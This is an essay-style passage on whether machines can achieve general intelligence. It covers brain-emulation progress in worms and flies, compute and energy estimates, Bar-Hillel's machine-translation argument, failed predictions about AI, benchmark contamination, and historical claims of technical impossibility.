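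This weakens the evolutionary argument much more than the emulation argument, because copying a brain does not require repeating the search that produced it, however lucky that search was. However, people would have to find out what to copy, a problem that artificial evolution would avoid.

### Can a computer simulate any physical system?

Chalmers's claim about simulating microscopic processes is close to the physical Church–Turing thesis. The best-known version comes from Deutsch's 1985 paper *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, which Penrose communicated to the Royal Society. Deutsch's principle is that a single universal computer, working by finite means, could perfectly simulate any physical system that finite resources can produce.

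He calls a simulation perfect if no series of experiments would reveal a statistical difference between the system and the computer when a physicist prepares and measures both in corresponding ways. A computer operates by "finite means" if each step takes at least some minimum time, involves only a finite part of the machine, and follows a rule that someone could write out in full.

A Turing machine fails this test even for a pendulum. In classical physics, the pendulum's angle can be any real number within its range, but a Turing machine has only as many possible inputs as there are whole numbers, and Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that quantum theory is compatible with his principle if this computer does the simulating. It would do some tasks faster than a Turing machine but compute exactly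 the same functions of whole numbers.

For most purposes, a simulation doesn't need to be perfect. A Turing machine can simulate the pendulum as closely as anyone likes by using more decimal places. Quanta Magazine (2015) gives a revised version of the principle, which requires the quantum computer to be efficient but allows it to approximate. At the time, nobody had derived even this version from the laws of physics. Physicists do not yet know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, so they can't say whether a computer could simulate a black hole evaporating.

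Deutsch called the principle empirical, did not claim to have proved it, and compared it to the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. He also saw nothing paradoxical in a physical device that computes something no Turing machine can.

### From physics to a simulated brain

Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument from Deutsch's principle to machine intelligence in order to reject it:

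1. The brain is a physical system of the kind Deutsch describes.
2. Physical laws determine how its state changes over time.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate those changes to any precision.
4. So nothing in principle prevents people from simulating a brain.

In quantum theory, the state of an isolated system at time *t* is

*ψ*(*t*) = *e*^(−*iHt*/*ħ*) *ψ*(0),

where *ψ*(0) is the starting state and *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy, including how its parts interact. Anyone who knows *H* and *ψ*(0) can in principle calculate every later state. A brain is not isolated, so the calculation would have to include its surroundings.

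Landgrebe and Smith reply first that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They are right, and Deutsch would agree. But the known gap in the evidence concerns quantum gravity, which few scientists apart from Penrose and Hameroff think matters in the brain. Physicists have thoroughly tested the laws that govern atoms at body temperature, so applying the principle to brains is less risky than applying it to black holes.

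Their second reply is that a simulation needs the right equations and a starting state. For a brain, that means specifying the interactions and the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with the environment. Nobody has such a model or could measure such a state.

They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain, so it would not predict an open-ended world. But people cannot predict the world either, and a simulated brain with cameras and microphones could respond to events as they happened.

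The second reply would be decisive if a simulation had to track every particle, but there are good reasons to think it does not. To run an old video game on a new computer, programmers reproduce the instructions the old console's processor carried out and ignore the electrons in its wires. Brains may not have such a convenient level of description, but people keep thinking while the molecules in their heads collide billions of times a second and their cells gradually replace most of their proteins. Thinking therefore cannot depend on the exact state of each particle.

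Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system, and point out that drugs and brain diseases impair that behaviour even when they disturb only part of how the brain works. This is evidence that some of the chemistry matters. But a few drinks change the signalling between huge numbers of neurons at once, so drunkenness does not show that each molecule's position matters.

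In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe the level of detail a brain emulation needs as a central, unresolved question. A model of neurons and their connections might be enough, or it might also have to include the brain's non-neuronal cells, direct electrical links between some neurons, or neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. They expect to find out by building models of small animals and comparing them with the real ones.

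### The roundworm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a map of its nervous system, including about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The work took fifteen years, and much of it was tracing neurons through printed microscope images with coloured pens.

Forty years later, nobody has fully emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals pass only from the simulated neurons to the body. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm includes feedback from the body and surroundings, and its simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as real worms do. The model contains 136 of the worm's neurons and reproduces little else of its behaviour.

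One difficulty is that a map of connections doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. In 2023 researchers used light to activate neurons in living worms and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not travel as the map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues found that existing simulations of the worm leave out neuropeptides, a large family of such chemicals.

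Landgrebe and Smith can reasonably cite the worm as evidence that adequate models are hard to get. But the modellers mostly lack measurements, which better instruments can supply. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the worm's neurons at once. In 2023 a group of scientists proposed to work out every neuron's responses by stimulating the neurons systematically, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. Brain emulation is also a small field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

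Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections, yet both crawl, feed and avoid harm. A modeller might need the exact wiring to copy one particular worm, but evidently has some freedom in the wiring when making something that behaves like a worm.

### The fruit fly

Fruit-fly models have progressed faster, although the fly's brain is several hundred times larger. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Sven Dorkenwald and his colleagues presented a connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of a female fly's brain. The finished version has 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. Software traced the neurons through microscope images, and correcting the first version took 33 person-years.

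Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the diagram into a working model by treating every neuron in a very simple way. The voltage *V* of each neuron changes according to

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *I*,

where *V*₀ is the resting voltage, *I* is the input from other neurons and *τ* sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little else went into the model. All the neurons had the same settings. The strength of each connection was the number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which was the same for the whole brain and which the team found by trial and error.

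When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and the team confirmed this by using light to switch on those neurons in living flies. The model also identified the circuit that flies use to groom their antennae. So a model that leaves out nearly all of a neuron's chemistry can still get some behaviour right, though the behaviour here was simple. *Connectomics 2.0*, from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, notes that most such models have dealt with simple functions that scientists already understood.

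In September 2026 researchers published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that carries signals to and from the body. Two months later a team from the Janelia research campus in Virginia presented a model that connects such a map to a simulated body. 许悦 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that the team linked each of the 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and also linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to neurons. When the simulated fly had to walk left or right, activity in the neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord resembled that in living flies. Activating those neurons while it walked forward made it turn.

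Other claims were less sound. In the spring of 2026 a company called Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a simulated body. Eon had connected the two with networks trained by rewarding successful walking. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team had already begun using similar training to make a fly's body walk under the control of a worm's connectome, and posted a paper online in response. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes another neuroscientist, Srinivas Turaga, who said any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that its model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Mineault found the same weakness in the fly-brain videos that spread online that September, including one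 in which a fly appeared to play a video game.

Brunton's hybrid is a reason not to judge an emulation by its behaviour alone. It also suggests that a machine can have an animal's ability without the animal's brain. For AGI, the second point matters more than whether the fly was a true copy, although walking is far short of general intelligence.

Mammal brains are much harder to map. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the original worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues also doubt that anyone will soon be able to record every neuron in a living mammal's brain. They plan to learn from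 small animals how a neuron's structure determines what it does, and then apply those rules to maps of larger brains.

### How much computing does a brain do?

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a human brain. One of his methods counts the signals that reach the brain's synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it would have to perform 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

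Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. These estimates are six years old, and they would be too low if much of the brain's work happens inside neurons in ways he did not count. Present hardware covers most of the range. The Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, does more than 10¹⁸ at higher precision.

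Speed alone does not make a computer intelligent, and Carlsmith's estimate assumed that somebody had written the right software. For emulation, memory and the connections between chips are a bigger hardware problem than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second and between one and two terabytes of memory. A single advanced chip of 2025 was fast enough but held only 0.288 terabytes, so the simulation has to run on several chips, and the connections between them limit its speed.

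### Energy and hardware limits

Dettmers's case against AGI also starts from the resources needed to move data. In 2022, the philosopher Paul Thagard argued more generally that all real information processing uses energy, and that the amount depends on the material that does the processing. He concluded that energy requirements undermine substrate independence, and that people should not use substrate independence to argue that AI is feasible.

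Thagard is right that the material matters in practice. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, as much as 35 human brains. Performing 10¹⁷ operations a second would take a hundred of these chips and 70 kilowatts, and 10²¹ would take a million chips and 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Moving data and cooling the chips would take more power still. But a machine that used as much power as a city could still be intelligent. To conclude from energy use that machine intelligence will never exist, Thagard would need to show that intelligence outside a living brain always takes more energy than anyone could supply.

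The known laws of physics set a much lower minimum. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would be using more than 200,000 times the minimum. Landauer's limit also applies to brains. On 20 watts, a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so it cannot be doing an unlimited amount of hidden computation of this kind.

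Engineers may never get close to Landauer's limit, and Dettmers could be right that present designs have little room left to improve. But the brain is a physical device that achieves human intelligence on 20 watts, so a better design exists. Synapses both store information and help process it, so the brain avoids much of the traffic between memory and processor that Dettmers describes. Some experimental chips already copy this arrangement.

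### Which machines, and when?

The case for an intelligent machine of some kind is stronger than the case for an intelligent digital computer. Suppose thinking depended on 300 two-state quantum components acting together. An ordinary computer that simulated them directly would in general have to keep track of 2³⁰⁰ numbers, far too many to store. A quantum computer might need only a few hundred components. If the brain used a non-computable process, as Penrose believes, neither kind of computer would be enough, and engineers would have to build something else. There is no good evidence that thinking works in either of these ways, but the existence argument does not rule them out. It would hold even if the only thinking devices people could ever learn to make were brains grown from living cells.

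The argument also doesn't show when machine intelligence might be built. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but nobody could have predicted from watching them that aeroplanes would arrive in 1903. Attempts to simulate brains have often taken longer than their supporters hoped. In 2005 the Blue Brain Project set out to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later took up related goals with about €1 billion. According to an essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

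The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that many of the scientists involved now see the emulation of a human brain as a matter of "when, not if", and probably a few decades away. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He was cautious about the next thirty years because the right software would be hard to find, and he could not estimate from either of his two arguments how long that would take.

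## Have machines done what they were said never to do?

Before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, people were already naming tasks they said machines would never do. These predictions are useful evidence about whether machine intelligence can be ruled out, because most of them came with the argument that the task needs some ingredient no machine can have. If a machine then does the task, either the task did not need the ingredient or the machine has it.

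### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whose sentence about a box in a pen Dreyfus later discussed, was probably the only person in 1952 who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. In 1960 he published what he called a demonstration that computers could not translate well without human help. In his survey of the research, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he wrote that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

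The argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In its example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." The word "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children to play in, and many languages have different words for the two. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose the second meaning, although every competent reader of English does so automatically. The computer lacked knowledge of the world, in this case the sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens.

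Bar-Hillel considered two replies. The first drew on Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the early research. Weaver had suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that context is enough only for readers who already know a good deal. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly choose the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it will wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen".

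His colleagues usually replied that somebody could give the machine the knowledge. He said this would take a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

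Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world. Macklovitch (1995) added that it needs the ability to reason about that knowledge, for instance about what follows when one object is inside another. Machines lacked both for a long time. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, 2020) tested neural translation systems on sentences that only common sense can disambiguate, and they chose correctly 60.1% of the time. In 2024 the translator Michael Farrell asked three systems to translate Bar-Hillel's own example into Italian. GPT-4 translated "pen" as *penna*, the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL chose *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen (Farrell, 2024, *You, human*).

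Nobody knew how to supply the knowledge, and Bar-Hillel wrongly inferred that nobody could. In Rapaport's terms, he presented an "Epistemic Cannot" as something stronger. He imagined people compiling the encyclopedia by hand, and the Cyc project later showed how badly that works. Language models instead acquire the knowledge by learning to predict the next word in billions of sentences, including sentences about toy boxes on shelves and in playpens, and about pens in pockets and drawers. A network predicts better if its connections reflect which things fit inside which, so training pushes them that way, and nobody has to enter the sizes. Like a person, the network does not have to store every fact about the eight chairs.

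He came close to seeing this. Bar-Hillel (1953) had written that automatic translation would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that learn, or a combination of the two. A present-day model with a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, and it learns. In the 1960 survey he doubted that machines unable to learn would ever translate consistently well. But Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, dismissed speculation about learning machines as premature at best. He wrote that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

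This prediction can be tested because he defined high quality as the standard of an average qualified translator, who sometimes makes mistakes, and he was comparing averages. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation has people mark the errors in translations by competing systems and in a human translation of the same texts. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed the results. In 2022 and 2023 the human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 the best system beat the human translation in all three pairs studied (English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese).

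The human translations varied a lot in quality. Annotators found errors in 19% of the segments for one language pair and 87% for another, so beating the human version does not always mean beating a good translator. The texts may also have been too easy. The organisers' report on the 2025 round, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

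For *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), volunteers wrote 3,456 harder examples in 109 languages, with rules for checking each translation. One is a modern version of the box in the pen: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Only men can hold that record, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. On 911 of the most difficult texts, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules about 40% of the time.

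That figure does not describe ordinary use, because the organisers accepted an example only if all but two of about ten systems failed it. When other fluent speakers rated whole translations without seeing the rules, they gave the human versions 81 points out of 100 and Gemini's 77. Once they had seen the rules, they gave the human versions 91 and Gemini's 68.

Zouhar and colleagues also showed the models the rules before they translated, and the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. So the models could usually produce the right translation, but without the rules they had failed to identify what it depended on. Dreyfus and Jaeger described this weakness, a failure to pick out what is relevant, though the models show it only some of the time. Machines still mistranslate sentences of Bar-Hillel's kind in 2026. But by the standard he set, they have caught up with human translators in some major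 languages.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's list

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to *originate* anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow an analysis but had "no power of *anticipating* any analytical relations or truths".

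Turing discussed this objection in 1950, pointing out that Lovelace was describing one machine on the evidence she had and had not shown that every machine would be the same. He also said that machines often surprised him, because he had not worked out all the consequences of his own instructions. A critic could blame his surprise on haste. Learning is a better answer to Lovelace. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that a computer could learn to play better draughts than the person who wrote its program. Samuel could order the machine to learn without knowing how to order it to play that well.

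In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that some expert commentators thought was a mistake. The program estimated that a human player would choose that move about once in ten thousand times, and it won the game. Machines can now also anticipate "analytical relations or truths", as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows. Critics can still object that such programs only rework what people gave them. Turing replied that human originality may also grow from seeds planted by teachers, or follow from well-known general principles.

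He also listed things that people said no machine would ever do. According to them, a machine would never learn from experience, make a mistake, use language correctly or produce anything really new. It would have no kindness, humour, initiative or moral sense, and it could not think about itself or vary its behaviour as much as a man does. Nor would it ever enjoy strawberries and cream, fall in love or win anyone's love.

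People who said machines would never do certain things seldom gave a reason. Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for one narrow purpose. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed the machines' lack of variety in behaviour to a practical limit, their small memories.

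Machines have since done several things on the list. They learn from experience, they use words properly most of the time, and some people say they have fallen in love with a chatbot. They also make mistakes. Turing distinguished faults in the machinery from wrong conclusions, and thought a machine that reasons from past cases could sometimes reach a wrong conclusion, as language models often do. Falling in love and enjoying strawberries are matters of experience, so a machine's performance cannot show whether it does either. A single model can now write a contract, debug a program and explain a joke, but no machine yet matches the variety of things a person does with both mind and hands.

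### What Dreyfus said about chess

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could *yet* play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old had beaten one of the best-known programs. This was a fair description of the programs of the time. He was answering the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A popular story says he had claimed that no computer would ever play good chess, but his 1965 remark was only about existing programs.

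The number of possible continuations in chess multiplies with each move, so no player can work through very many of them. Dreyfus held that a good human player first senses where something interesting is happening on the board and only then starts to work through the moves. He thought programs lacked this dim awareness of the whole position, so he expected those that relied on search to run into difficulty.

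In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play, but a machine could win by examining far more positions than any person can.

Later programs came closer to the ability Dreyfus described. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, beat the leading conventional program, Stockfish, in 2017 while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network that reached grandmaster strength in fast online games by rating the possible moves in a position directly, without searching ahead. Whether or not the network has anything like human awareness, it has the skill Dreyfus thought computers would lack.

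### Claims about language models

Language models have prompted new predictions about what machines will never do, and some of these failed quickly. In a podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. People find it obvious that the object moves too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this. He said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", was "never gonna learn about this", because it would lack experience of the physical world. GPT-4, released fourteen months later, answered questions of this kind correctly.

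LeCun made the same mistake as Bar-Hillel, because a model can learn a regularity that no sentence states. Perhaps no book states the rule about tables, but many stories mention someone who carries a tray of glasses or bumps a desk and spills the coffee. LeCun's broader view, that learning from text will not be enough for human-level intelligence, does not depend on this example.

In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in The New York Times that the predictions of machine-learning systems would "always be superficial and dubious". Their example was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people cannot reason with John. They said such systems might well take it to mean that John will not talk to anyone, because the systems cannot explain the rules of English syntax. The claim was cautiously worded, but readers could test it, and ChatGPT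 could already give the correct reading.

Other specific failures were real when critics reported them. *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, a web page at New York University, lists examples such as "The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working." ChatGPT translated this into French as if the mechanic were a device that had broken down, but Google Translate and DeepL got it right, so the error was limited to particular systems.

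Farrell made a bolder claim from a similar example. *Brian di Nazareth* is the Italian title of the film *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, and GPT-4 repeatedly failed to give the English title when it translated a sentence about the film. Farrell concluded that if Bar-Hillel was right about the need for inference, no language model would ever be large enough. But he also says that a competent human translator would check the title. A model connected to a film database can check it too, so the example does not establish any limit on language models. Failed predictions like these are easier to remember than correct ones, so we cannot judge from a handful of them how often critics are wrong.

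### Forecasts that promised too much

Supporters of AI have made the opposite mistake at least as publicly. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a machine that translated Russian into English. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, it had 250 words and six grammar rules, yet it led people to expect high-quality translation soon. In 1957 Erwin Reifler, who led a research group in Seattle, believed the remaining linguistic problems would be solved before long for a number of important languages. He also expected that within about two years a device would be able to read a whole page at a glance. Oettinger (1963), who broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel, blamed "over-zealous propagandists" for such hopes.

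In the most famous forecast, Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". In 1985 they could not reliably recognise a face or understand ordinary speech. Such forecasts have continued. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

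Many of these forecasters solved the easy part of a problem and assumed that the rest would take a similar effort. Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy" and said that the last 20% of the work takes many times the effort of the first 80%. He was right about that, as the history of translation since 1960 shows. But he added that a few per cent would remain "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort", and he had no more evidence for this than Reifler had for his dates.

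Simon's failed forecast is good evidence against trusting confident dates. Like any missed forecast, it bears on "not soon" and not on "never".

### Do the test results mean anything?

Landgrebe and Smith deny that recent successes show general ability. They argue that models do well on standard tests, or benchmarks, largely because the training data contains the questions and answers, a problem called contamination. A student who has seen the exam paper may likewise score highly without knowing the subject.

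Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model must change the code to pass the project's own tests, and by early 2026 the best systems were solving nearly 80% of the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected working solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

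Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject working code lower it. If the tests for all 82 flawed problems rejected good solutions, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might score only 418 out of 500, or about 84%. A score near 80% is therefore hard to interpret, because it could come from a very good programmer or from a weaker one who had memorised some of the solutions.

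Landgrebe and Smith compare these scores with SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that was not publicly available. Leading models solved about 23% of its problems when it came out, against more than 70% on the older test. They acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the drop. They also report that some companies privately entered many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and published only the best result.

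These are sound criticisms of the benchmarks. Researchers can test whether the ability is real with problems that no model could have seen. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues published *TheoPhysEval*, a test of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, until a check found that the mistake was in the human solution. Remembering the answer key cannot explain this score, especially on the problems where the key was wrong.

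Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail once testers kept their data secret and continually renewed it. The physics result goes against that prediction. They could reply that the calculations have definite answers, whereas their argument is about open-ended situations.

Models score lower on newer tests of less tidy work. In October 2026 the software company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a change to a program by whether the people who maintain it would accept it. This is stricter than passing a set of tests, because maintainers also care whether the code is clear and fits the rest of the project. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. That is far above the zero one would expect if the older scores had come only from memorization, but far below what an employer would want from an unsupervised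 programmer.

### What machines still do poorly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

The way companies train models helps explain the difference. If a computer can check an answer, as it can with a proof or a program, a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Nobody has an automatic check for a wise business strategy or a good novel. For tasks like these, companies often use a second AI model as the judge, which can be wrong. When given no specific rules to apply, all six AI judges in the translation study by Zouhar and colleagues rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones, but human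 raters preferred the human translations. A model trained to score well with those judges might not translate any better.

Reliability is another weakness. The evaluation organisation METR reported in November 2026 that public models can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, but they fail half the time on tasks of that length. An employee who failed that often would need close supervision. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. Bar-Hillel recommended a similar arrangement for translation in 1960, with a human editor correcting the machine's draft.

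Physical work also remains hard for machines, particularly when it involves soft objects or hands with many fingers. The failures in translation show that a model can have all the knowledge a task requires and still miss the detail that matters.

None of these weaknesses has yet proved permanent. METR found that models were also improving on open-ended tasks, which are hard to score. So the gap in performance between checkable and open-ended tasks could widen even while both improve. That gap would support the "never" claim only if performance on open-ended tasks stopped improving and someone could explain why no other method would help.

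### Is it fair to move the goal?

Supporters of AI complain that whenever a machine does something people thought required intelligence, critics decide it did not require intelligence after all. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is known for saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

Critics are sometimes right to change their minds about a test. In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but it could only play chess. This showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence, so people who dropped it were learning from evidence. Landgrebe and Smith are also right to drop a benchmark when its answers have leaked.

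A task can show that an argument is wrong even if it is a poor test of intelligence. Bar-Hillel said that translation needs knowledge no program could have. His argument fails because machines now do what he said they could not. A critic may still reasonably say that good translation doesn't prove general intelligence. If the critic then says that some other task needs knowledge no program could have, we should ask how that task differs from translation.

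Replacing a test only because a machine has passed it is an evasion. A critic can avoid suspicion of this by explaining what the old test failed to measure and naming in advance a result that would count against the new claim. Landgrebe and Smith partly meet this standard by asking for secret and constantly renewed tests, but they do not say what score would change their minds.

The Last Translation Benchmark is designed to stay difficult. Its organisers plan to add new examples and to update the models that contributors try to defeat. This helps engineers find weaknesses, but low scores on the benchmark would be misleading as evidence that machines never improve, because whichever models were current would score low however good translation became.

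Supporters also change the goal, usually by making it easier to reach. Brockman and Huang said AGI had arrived but gave no standard that anyone could check. Bar-Hillel did better in 1960 by choosing the average qualified translator as his standard, because people can still test a machine against it.

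## What past declarations of technical impossibility got wrong and right

Bar-Hillel was one of many experts who called something impossible before somebody did it. People who expect machine intelligence often cite such mistakes, especially those about flight and atomic power, as a reason to distrust any claim of impossibility. But some of these claims have held for centuries, so to judge a new one we need to know how the reasoning behind the mistakes differed from the reasoning that held.

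Some of the best-known quotations are unreliable. Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the late nineteenth century, supposedly said in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but nobody has traced the sentence to him. He did write in an 1896 letter that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. Charles Duell, head of the US Patent Office in 1899, supposedly said that everything that can be invented has been invented, but nobody has found a source for that either.

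### Comte and the chemistry of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte tried to define what astronomers could ever know. His argument in *Cours de philosophie positive* was roughly this:

1. Sight is the only sense that reaches the stars, so an intelligent but blind species would have no astronomy.
2. People can therefore learn about the stars only what visual observation can show them.
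3. Visual observation can show shapes, distances, sizes and motions.
4. So nobody could ever study the chemical composition of the stars by any means.

Comte admitted that it would be rash to fix such limits exactly, and remarked that people who know no mathematics do not believe anyone can measure the distance to a planet. He recommended suspending judgement when it was unclear whether visual observation could answer a question. He also expected astronomers to measure the distances of some stars before long, and Friedrich Bessel did so in 1838.

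Comte was wrong about chemistry because light carries more information than he thought. A prism spreads sunlight into a band of colours crossed by dark lines. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of these lines by 1814, but nobody knew what caused them. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element gives out and absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths. Sodium in a flame glows at the same yellow wavelengths as a pair of dark lines in sunlight, so the Sun's atmosphere contains sodium. Astronomers soon identified elements in other stars the same way.

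The physics department at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, points out that spectroscopy is a kind of visual observation. So Comte could have been right that everything we know about the stars comes from looking at them, and still wrong that we could never learn their chemistry. He had listed what looking could reveal and treated the list as complete, when by his own rule he should have suspended judgement.

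### Newcomb and the flying machine

Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American astronomers of his time, used geometry to argue against flying machines. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a machine, its weight increases eightfold (2³) but its wing area only fourfold (2²), so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. Newcomb concluded in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) that the first machine to fly would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and able to carry nothing heavier than an insect. Animals seemed to follow the same rule. Insects fly easily, while the condor, which weighs much less than a man, was said to struggle to fly after a large meal.

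The law is correct, but lift also depends on speed. In modern notation,

*L* = ½*ρv*²*SC*,

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the wing area and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Because lift grows with the square of speed, the doubled machine can support eight times the weight if it flies about 1.41 times as fast.

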